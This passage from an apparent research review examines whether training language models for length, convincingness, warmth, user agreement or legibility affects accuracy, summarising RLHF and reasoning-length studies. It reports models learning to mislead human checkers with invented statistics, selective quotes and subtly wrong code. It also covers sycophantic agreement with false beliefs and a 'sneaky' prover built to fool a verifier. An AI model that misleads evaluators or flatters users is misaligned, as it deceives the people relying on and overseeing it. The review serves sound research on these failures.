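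A useful control would be to ask the original model for answers of about 170 tokens without training it. If accuracy stayed at 0.56, the shorter length would not be the cause of the drop. The result comes from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Training also capped responses at 256 tokens, so the result is not evidence about long answers.

### Correcting the reward model

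Developers can try to remove only the part of a score that is due to length, instead of applying a flat penalty. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, plot the scores of many responses against their lengths, fit a smooth curve and subtract its value from each score. They report that this method, which needs no further training, improved the results of 33 reward models on the RewardBench benchmark by 3.11 points on average. The method assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average. If longer responses are more complete, the subtraction removes points they should keep.

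Lamparth and colleagues tested this correction on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had examined, using each for best-of-64 sampling from a small Llama model. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the correction reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, averaged in absolute value across the five models. These figures pool responses to different prompts, but best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. Among those, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

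Suppose requests for essays get long responses with high scores, and requests for a date get short responses with low scores. Length and score then correlate across prompts, even if the reward model ignores length among responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the overall trend would take points from longer essays and so create a preference for shorter ones. This fits the AlpacaEval result, where the four newer reward models all ended up favoring shorter responses. If harder math problems get longer responses and lower scores, the same subtraction adds points for length. On grade-school math problems, all five reward models did end up favoring longer responses.

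Those math problems have known solutions, so they provide an outcome measure. The table shows how often the selected response was correct on 807 problems. The last column gives the results after a correction by Fein and colleagues, which finds and removes a direction in the reward model's activations that separates long responses from short ones.

| Reward model | No correction | Curve subtracted | Direction removed |
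|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Eight of the ten corrections changed accuracy by less than one point, or fewer than eight problems. The other two lowered accuracy for the AllenAI model and raised it for the old DeBERTa model, which had by far the strongest preference for longer responses to the same problem (a correlation of 0.30). DeBERTa's gain came from removing the internal direction, which brought that correlation to about zero. Subtracting the curve reduced it almost as much, to 0.02, without improving accuracy. The lower correlation alone therefore can't explain the gain, and the direction that Fein and colleagues removed probably encoded something besides length.

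AlpacaEval has no known answers, so Lamparth and colleagues used an AI judge's win rate, adjusted for length. By that measure, removing the direction helped four reward models and hurt one, while subtracting the curve helped two and hurt two. The adjustment is imperfect, though. In an earlier test that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's adjusted win rate varied from 23% to 29% when it was told to write longer or shorter answers.

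A correction for length can also fail because some prompts call for longer answers. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) divided the WebGPT comparisons by whether annotators favored the longer answer. They tested two corrections that treat every prompt alike. One balances the training data by length. The other, Odin, trains separate outputs for length and quality, then discards the length output. Their own method keeps both outputs and adds a component that estimates from the prompt how much length should count.

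| Method | Errors where annotators favored the longer answer | Errors on the other pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19% | 64% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | 44% | 37% | 59.1% |
| Odin | 45% | 39% | 57.9% |
| Adjusted to the prompt | 30% | 47% | 63.2% |

Part of this pattern follows from how the pairs were divided, since reducing the reward for length makes any reward model less accurate where the longer answer won and more accurate where it lost. Overall accuracy, which is more informative, fell by 3 to 4 points under the uniform corrections, so those corrections removed something that helped predict the votes. The adaptive method raised it by one point.

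Bu and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the answers. The adaptive policy averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the policy trained without a correction, and won 37% of its comparisons and lost 28%. The policy trained on balanced data averaged 125 tokens, and won 25% and lost 45%. These results suggest that the right length depends on the prompt, but the votes and GPT-4o's choices measure preference rather than how often each policy was correct.

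Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) address padding more directly in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. They have a language model rewrite responses at different lengths and use an automatic classifier to check that the meaning is unchanged. When such a rewrite changes a reward model's ranking, they retrain the model on pairs of equal length. In principle, this stops it from rewarding padding while it still rewards content, which is safer than assuming that long and short answers are equally good. They report that the resulting policy gives more concise answers, but this doesn't show whether the answers are correct more often.

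### Longer reasoning

Length has a clearer effect on correctness in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Developers train these models with verifiable rewards, where a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. The score then measures correctness directly, and researchers can add a reward or penalty for length to see how accuracy changes.

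*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) reports something similar for models that answer questions about images and space, where reasoning beyond about 1,200 to 1,500 tokens brought no benefit. On questions that its largest model answered correctly without written reasoning but incorrectly with it, the reasoning was 1.41 times as long as the average.

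Comparing the accuracy of longer and shorter answers can't show that the extra length caused the errors, because harder questions take more steps and also produce more mistakes. *ThinknCheck* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell as answers got longer in a small model that checks claims against documents, and warns for this reason that length is not the cause.

*Re²* (2026) controlled for problem difficulty by sampling 128 responses to each problem. Among responses to the same problem, longer ones were still less accurate. The paper attributes this to bad starts, which lead to both long responses and wrong answers. To test this, it cut responses off at various points and had the model continue from there. The longer the model had followed a wrong path, the lower its chance of recovering. If this explanation is right, forcing the model to stop early would shorten the response without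 repairing the bad start.

Training experiments provide better evidence because researchers control the pressure on length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models on math problems, and one of them also on programming. Within each setting, they fixed the number of training steps and varied the type and strength of the length penalty, which produced policies with a wide range of average output lengths.

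In many of these settings, accuracy rose with length up to a middle value and then leveled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems. The best policy with a length penalty used about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7% of the problems, while the policy without a penalty used over 12,000 and solved 19.5%. One model showed the same rise and fall under three forms of penalty, which makes it less likely that the curve is a side effect of one formula. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, however, the policy without a penalty did as well as the best penalized one or slightly better.

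Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers per problem and checked whether the most frequent one was correct. The most frequent answer kept getting more accurate as answers got longer, even where individual answers became less accurate.

| | Correct answers, problem 1 | Correct answers, problem 2 | Average accuracy | Most frequent answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning | 90% | 30% (one wrong answer: 40%) | 60% | 1 of 2 |
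| Long reasoning | 60% | 45% (wrong answers scattered) | 52.5% | 2 of 2 |

Longer reasoning makes the correct answer the most frequent one on both problems, but it also produces more stray wrong answers. So even with the same model and problems, medium reasoning works better here if the developer takes a single response, while long reasoning works better if the developer samples many responses and takes the most frequent answer.

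In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how accuracy varies with response length on easier and harder questions. They sampled responses from three Qwen3 models and grouped math questions by how often the model solved them. Accuracy hardly varied with length on questions the model solved more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and fell as responses got shorter or longer. Some of this peak may come from the calculation, because correct responses tend to be close to their own average length.

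They then trained models in both directions, with L as the length of the reasoning and L_max as the maximum allowed:

short reward = correctness − L/L_max

long reward = correctness + L/L_max

The short reward made Qwen3-1.7B's responses shorter on questions of every difficulty. Accuracy stayed about the same on the hardest questions and dropped slightly on the easiest. It improved on many of the questions that the original model had solved between a quarter and half of the time. He and colleagues suggest that on these questions the model often reaches the right answer, then replaces it with a wrong one as it continues reasoning.

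The effects worsened with longer training. Under the reward for short responses, Qwen3-4B's responses at first became shorter without losing accuracy, but their average length later rose again, mostly because wrong responses grew longer. Under the reward for long responses, responses became longer, but the later growth came with more repetition of the same steps.

The short reward can favor a quick wrong answer over a real attempt. A policy that solves a problem 30% of the time and uses half the maximum length gets an average reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, whereas a wrong answer given at once gets about zero. The training method adds to this problem because it compares several responses to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If all the responses are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and even small differences in length get full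 weight. This would explain a policy that gives up early, but not one whose wrong answers grow longer. He and colleagues conjecture that the pressure for brevity eventually damaged the policy's ability to complete a solution, so it produced incoherent text instead. One of the penalties that Nohara and colleagues tested applies only to correct answers, so it doesn't reward short wrong ones.

He and colleagues propose deciding separately for each question whether to reward shorter or longer responses. During training, they sort the sampled responses by length and compare the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. They then reward length in the direction of the more accurate half. If the halves tie, length doesn't affect the reward. On a 2026 math competition, they report accuracy up to 4 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. They also report that Qwen3-4B trained this way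 used an average of 37% fewer tokens than the original model.

However, comparing the two halves is noisy. With eight responses that are each right half the time regardless of length, the halves would have different numbers of correct responses in about 73% of cases, purely by chance. These differences go in each direction equally often, so they should largely cancel out over many questions.

### The verdict by task and amount

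In competition math and programming, the length of a response partly indicates whether it is correct. Accuracy suffers when reasoning is too short, and more reasoning can keep improving it for thousands of tokens before accuracy levels off or falls. A fixed reward per token therefore encourages longer reasoning even beyond the length at which accuracy peaks, while a fixed penalty discourages it even below that length. The best length also depends on the model, the difficulty of the question and the number of responses the developer samples, so no single target will suit a whole training set.

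There is no good evidence that longer answers to short factual questions are more often correct. The strongest length penalty in the TriviaQA experiment did real harm, but the harm came through training and may not have been due to length. On grade-school math, a reward model's preference for length mostly made little difference to which answers it got right, though DeBERTa may be an exception.

The evidence is weakest for explanations, advice and other open-ended answers, where reward models have most often made answers longer. Nearly all of it consists of preferences from people or AI judges. Longer answers are probably more complete up to a point, but to find out whether they are also more accurate, a developer would have to check their claims one by one at several lengths.

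## Do answers become more accurate when a model is trained to sound convincing, agreeable or warm?

In several experiments, models trained to sound convincing, agreeable or warm did not become more accurate. Some gave more wrong answers than before, while others were wrong about as often but misled more of the people who checked them. Such training need not affect accuracy, because a model can sound surer, kinder or more agreeable without changing its claims.

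### Convincingness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models on rewards that imitate human approval, then measured how often people approved wrong answers. One model answered two-option questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading comprehension data set, and argued for each choice. Another wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, where a program is correct only if it passes all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

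For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, but evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, an average of 2.4 per program. They therefore gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two easiest supplied tests, and 0 to the rest. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between correctness and human verdicts.

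Thirty-five experienced readers checked answers about a passage, with the text in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python checked programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them, and earned more for correct verdicts.

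| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first setting, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained.

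The evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model also divided its programs into fewer functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. On the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for its choice, with invented statistics or selective quotations that evaluators found more convincing.

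As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with correctness as the reward, and people evaluated the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval of wrong answers rose much less than in the main experiment. The models could therefore have become more accurate in the main experiment, and they did not because of the reward used there. Overall approval rose only slightly or fell in the control, so a developer who relied on approval might have rejected the more accurate model. On the reading task, the correctness reward depended only on which option the model chose, so its arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

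By the outcome test, these rewards gave points for something that made errors harder to detect without making answers more correct. The experiment does not isolate convincingness, because training increased whatever the rewards favored. The programming result in particular may be due more to the weakness of two easy tests than to a persuasive manner. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and early 2024. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more of the errors.

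### Persuasion with and without an opponent

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same reading data set, but the judges could not see the passage. In one setup, a single model that had read the passage argued for one of the two options, which was correct half the time. In the other, two copies of the model argued for opposite options over three rounds. The models could quote from the passage, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

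To make the models more persuasive, Khan and colleagues sampled up to 16 versions of each argument and had another language model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. This procedure did not use the correct answers. The table shows how often judges chose the correct option when GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments and each was picked from 16 versions.

| | No adviser | One adviser | Two debaters |
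|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the experiments with AI judges, verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. The options the models were assigned to argue for did not change, so these results measure the judges' accuracy rather than the models'.

With one adviser, the judge's accuracy depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. If the adviser is right half the time, then

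accuracy = ½ · P(accept | right) + ½ · (1 − P(accept | wrong))

Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of right and wrong answers and accepts 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 60%. If better arguments raise these figures to 90% and 80%, accuracy falls to 55%. If an adviser always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50%. Khan and colleagues found that selecting persuasive arguments helped advisers on the wrong side more than those on the right side. This is probably because arguments for the right answer were already convincing and had less room to improve.

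In a debate, a persuasive argument for the wrong option competes with an equally well-selected argument for the right one. Khan and colleagues described persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results:

P(right side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the right side's rating minus the wrong side's. If both ratings rise by 100 points, d and the judge's accuracy stay the same. In the experiment, the right side gained more. An advantage of 100 points corresponds to an accuracy of 64%, and one of 200 points to 76%. The passage supports the right answer, so a better debater on that side can find stronger quotations and point out what the opponent has left out. When a single adviser argues for the wrong answer, there is no opponent to do either.

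A chatbot that answers a user's question is closer to the single adviser, but it is usually right more than half the time. If it is right 90% of the time, and the same increase in persuasiveness raises the user's acceptance of right answers from 70% to 90% and of wrong answers from 50% to 80%, the user's accuracy rises from 68% to 83%, even though the user accepts more of the wrong answers. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can therefore show harm where ordinary use would show an average benefit, so the developer has to decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

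### Warmth

The best evidence on a single feature of manner concerns warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models from 2024 (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to give warmer answers. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts, then fine-tuned each model to imitate the rewrites. An automatic measure and human ratings both confirmed that the models' answers became warmer.

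The original and warm models then answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical cases), and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked its grades against human ones. The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

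Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or a wrong guess to the questions.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several regressions with slightly different baselines, so small differences between rows mean little. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for unmodified questions.

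Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same responses, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across models and conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. Warm models made more errors than cold ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Qwen-32b and Llama-70b used the same training settings for both styles, but GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for the cold version, so the difference between its warm and cold versions may not be due to style alone.

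Length does not explain the effect either. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were wrong somewhat more often. But adjusting for length only reduced the increase in error rate from warmth training from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing an ordinary model to be warm also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

These comparisons make it unlikely that fine-tuning itself caused the errors, but it is less clear which part of warmth did. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the study, includes the rewriting instructions, which called for reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. A model trained on many examples of validated feelings may start to validate beliefs as well. Friendly language without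 the validation might do less damage, but none of the runs separated the two. The rewrites may also have introduced some mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of them with the originals, and even if all 50 preserved the facts, up to about 6% of the full set could still have changed them.

The warm models also did about as well as the originals on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on grade-school math, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Similarly, in the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, TriviaQA accuracy fell while MMLU accuracy held steady. In both cases, a developer who measured only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the damage.

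The study provides little evidence about how much warmth is too much. Ibrahim and colleagues saved versions of the models at several points in training but compared accuracy only for the originals and the versions after two passes through the data, when warmth had nearly stopped increasing. A version with less warmth training might have lost less accuracy, or none. They also trained the models to imitate warm examples rather than to maximize a reward, and a model trained with a reward model that favors warmth might learn other ways to score well. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but did not test this.

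### Agreement with the user

Warmth training increased agreement with false beliefs even though nobody rewarded agreement. Preference training can reward agreement directly if annotators favor responses that take the user's side. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this preference makes a model agree more often.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with it, and suppose that all the others correct it. As before, a KL-penalized policy weights each response by exp(r/β), where r is its score. Let m₁ be the average weight among the agreeing responses and m₀ the average among the correcting ones. The share of agreeing responses then changes by

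p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

so agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose that 20% of responses agree and that each of them scores 0.1 points higher than every correcting response. With β at 0.1, optimization raises the share to 40%. If only 1% of responses had agreed at the start, the share would rise to just 2.7%. A policy that rarely agrees with a false belief is therefore fairly safe from a small error in the reward.

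Under weak optimization, the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses determine which group becomes more common, but a few extreme scores can reverse the direction when optimization is strong. Suppose that every correcting response scores 0.1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the remaining 1% score 2. Correcting responses have the higher average (0.1 compared with 0.02), and with β at 1 the share of agreeing responses falls slightly, from 20% to 19.4%. With β at 0.2, which makes optimization stronger, the share rises from 20% to 97%, and nearly all the agreeing responses are ones that score 2.

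Shapira and colleagues also traced the difference in average scores to the annotators. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the annotators' choices exactly, the difference equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when annotators choose agreement more often. Suppose there are ten agreeing responses and one correction, and annotators prefer nine of the agreeing responses 60% of the time but the tenth only 1% of the time. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average score is higher for correction because the strong rejection of one response outweighs the mild preference for the others. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias toward agreement is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the response, as on Chatbot Arena, since that person may share the mistake.

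To see how common the problem is, they used questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and similar sets. The user either suggested a wrong answer or asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

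They then used best-of-N sampling. As N increased, the selected responses agreed with the false belief more often on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on the rest. They had grouped the prompts using scores for a different model's responses, so in this case a test on one model's responses correctly predicted the direction of change for another. Such predictions can also fail, as the theorem by Lamparth and colleagues shows. A model also agreed with false beliefs more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

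On these prompts, a response that agrees with the user is wrong, so more agreement means more wrong answers. The effect on accuracy across all users depends on how often users are right. Suppose that training raises agreement by 10 percentage points for right and wrong beliefs alike, and that the model's answer is correct whenever it disagrees with a wrong user. Accuracy then rises by 6 points (8 − 2) if 80% of users are right, but falls by 2 points (4 − 6) if only 40% are. Average accuracy could improve while users with false beliefs get worse answers. Shapira and colleagues tested only false beliefs, so they did not measure the overall change.

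They also derived a correction, which subtracts a penalty

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

from every agreeing response to a prompt with a false belief, whenever this number is positive. In the example where agreement scored 0.1 points too high, the penalty is exactly 0.1. They proved that it keeps agreement at the reference policy's level while changing the optimized policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. However, it does not reduce agreement that the reference policy already had, and it requires a way to recognize both the false belief and the agreement. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a policy with it, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

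### Ease of checking

If people approve wrong answers because they can't find the errors, a developer could reward answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this ease of checking "legibility" and test it on grade-school math with models from the GPT-4 family.

They first trained a model only to reach the correct final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible. As training continued, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

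Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round first trains the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. The prover then trains to write solutions that the verifier scores highly, with the highest rewards going to correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In later rounds, a new verifier also trains on the prover's earlier solutions, so tricks that worked on the previous verifier become less effective.

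Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. They treated this as an attack on the verifier, which succeeded if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Attacks on verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute succeeded until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack on verifiers ten times that size succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier thus became safer as the verifier got better at detecting errors.

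With the full game, the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and contractors got faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, contractors judged its solutions about as well as those from the model before training, although the prover now solved many more problems. Sneaky solutions became harder for contractors to judge correctly as training went on, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

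The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Part of the loss may come from the training setup rather than legibility itself. A single model played both the helpful and sneaky provers, with different prompts, and its accuracy in the helpful role dropped toward the end of each round, possibly because training for the sneaky role was changing the same weights.

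Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the final answers. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
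| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so it could lose little accuracy. Making the solutions easier to check is harder, and the evidence that the translator did so is thin. Kim and Lee found that the translations were generally shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could judge them more accurately. Their solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. They also note that the prover in their ordinary game wrote its proof without reasoning first, which may partly explain its low accuracy.

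The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and in those cases the translator has to present a wrong answer. An honest translation would make the error easy to see, but the reward doesn't clearly encourage this. Kim and Lee compare four translations of each solution, and a translation that keeps a wrong answer gets −2 if the verifier finds it less convincing than average. If the verifier finds it more convincing than average, the penalty is proportional to the difference and, with four translations, always smaller than 2. The translator therefore does best by making a wrong answer look slightly more convincing than average. To test whether this misleads people, researchers would need to have them check correct and incorrect translations under a time limit, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their provers' solutions.

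## Do the features that readers prefer help them understand, decide or finish a task?

How much an answer helps a reader depends on whether they understand it and notice any errors, as well as on whether it is correct. The experiments on convincing and legible answers measured how well people checked a model's output. Other researchers have measured how well people learn, make decisions or finish tasks using that output.

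### What a user study can measure

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how to take a new painkiller. Researchers could measure the patient's satisfaction by asking how good the answer was, and confidence by asking how likely it is to be correct. They could measure comprehension by asking how many hours the answer said to leave between doses, and decision quality by having the patient choose a dose and comparing it with the one a pharmacist recommends.

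An answer can do well on one measure, such as reader satisfaction, and badly on another, such as understanding or the quality of the reader's decision. A patient may be pleased with a correct answer they misunderstood, or may understand a wrong answer and take the wrong dose as a result. Preference data mostly measures satisfaction, because annotators choose the response they like better and rarely have to act on it.

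Confidence is harder to interpret, because readers should be more confident in right answers and less confident in wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well readers' confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. They score it the same way Lamparth and colleagues scored a policy's stated confidence, with 0.5 being no better than chance. If longer explanations added 15 points to every rating, readers would be more confident, but their discrimination would stay the same.

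### Explanations and confidence

Longer explanations had roughly this effect in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). In the study, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o had answered TriviaQA questions. The models chose their answers before explaining them, so the style of an explanation could not affect whether the answer was correct.

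In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Their discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers discriminated much better, at 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful, but readers got little of it from the explanations.

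The second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied two features. Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's typical responses were 115, 34 and 9 words long, respectively. Surer wording and longer explanations both made readers more confident. But discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis moderately favored no real difference. By this measure, the extra length increased readers' trust without helping them decide which answers to trust.

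The design may have hidden a small benefit of longer explanations. The models expressed certainty because they were instructed to, whether or not their answers were likely to be right, so this wording gave readers no useful information and probably made their ratings less accurate at every length. Most participants also knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Someone who knew more might use a long explanation to find a mistake.

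Confident wording can help if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment using only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. Because the researchers selected these responses after the experiment, the analysis can't show how people would react once they learned from experience that a model's "not sure" was reliable.

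Even so, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. A reader who knows that an answer is doubtful still may not know the right one, and these participants had no other source to check. A patient who can call a pharmacist would probably benefit more from an honest "not sure". All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave hedged answers lower scores, even when the answers were correct. If a policy learned from such scores to sound sure of everything, its wording would no longer vary in the way that helped these readers.

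Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but the accuracy of their predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

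Hong and Roth treat the two-point rise as a modest benefit, but it could easily be chance. Each percentage comes from 700 predictions, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points even if all the predictions are independent. Confidence rose much more, although practice may have contributed, since the explanations came in the second phase. The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can mislead. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one volunteer took this to mean it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail that did not determine the model's next answer. The study measured how well people understand the model, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people answer the questions themselves.

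Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured that directly. They asked 308 people in the United States to answer eight two-choice factual questions each, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had known the answers. Theta was right half the time, and Kim and colleagues varied whether its answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The first two columns show how often participants gave the correct answer. The other two show what the average would be if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time and people reacted to its answers in the same way.

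| Added to Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average if Theta is right 50% of the time | Average if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta's advice, which helped when the advice was right and hurt when it was wrong. The 4.6-point drop with wrong answers has a standard error of about 3 points, so on its own it could be chance. We can be more confident that the explanations did not help people reject wrong answers. Participants rated Theta's justification at 5.52 on a seven-point scale when it explained a right answer and 5.51 when it explained a wrong one. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to reward explanations without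 distinguishing sound ones from false ones.

Participants also wanted to ask a follow-up question about only 28% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation, compared with about 65% of those that didn't. Kim and colleagues treat the wish to ask more as a partial sign of dissatisfaction. In this experiment, then, more satisfied users were also less likely to keep looking for the error.

Despite this, explanations passed the outcome test on average. At the effect sizes in the table, they improve decisions whenever the chatbot is right more than about 30% of the time, and most chatbots are right far more often than that on ordinary factual questions. As with a persuasive adviser, though, explanations that improve decisions on average could still do more harm than good where accepting a wrong answer has very serious consequences, as it may in medicine.

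### Sources and visible contradictions

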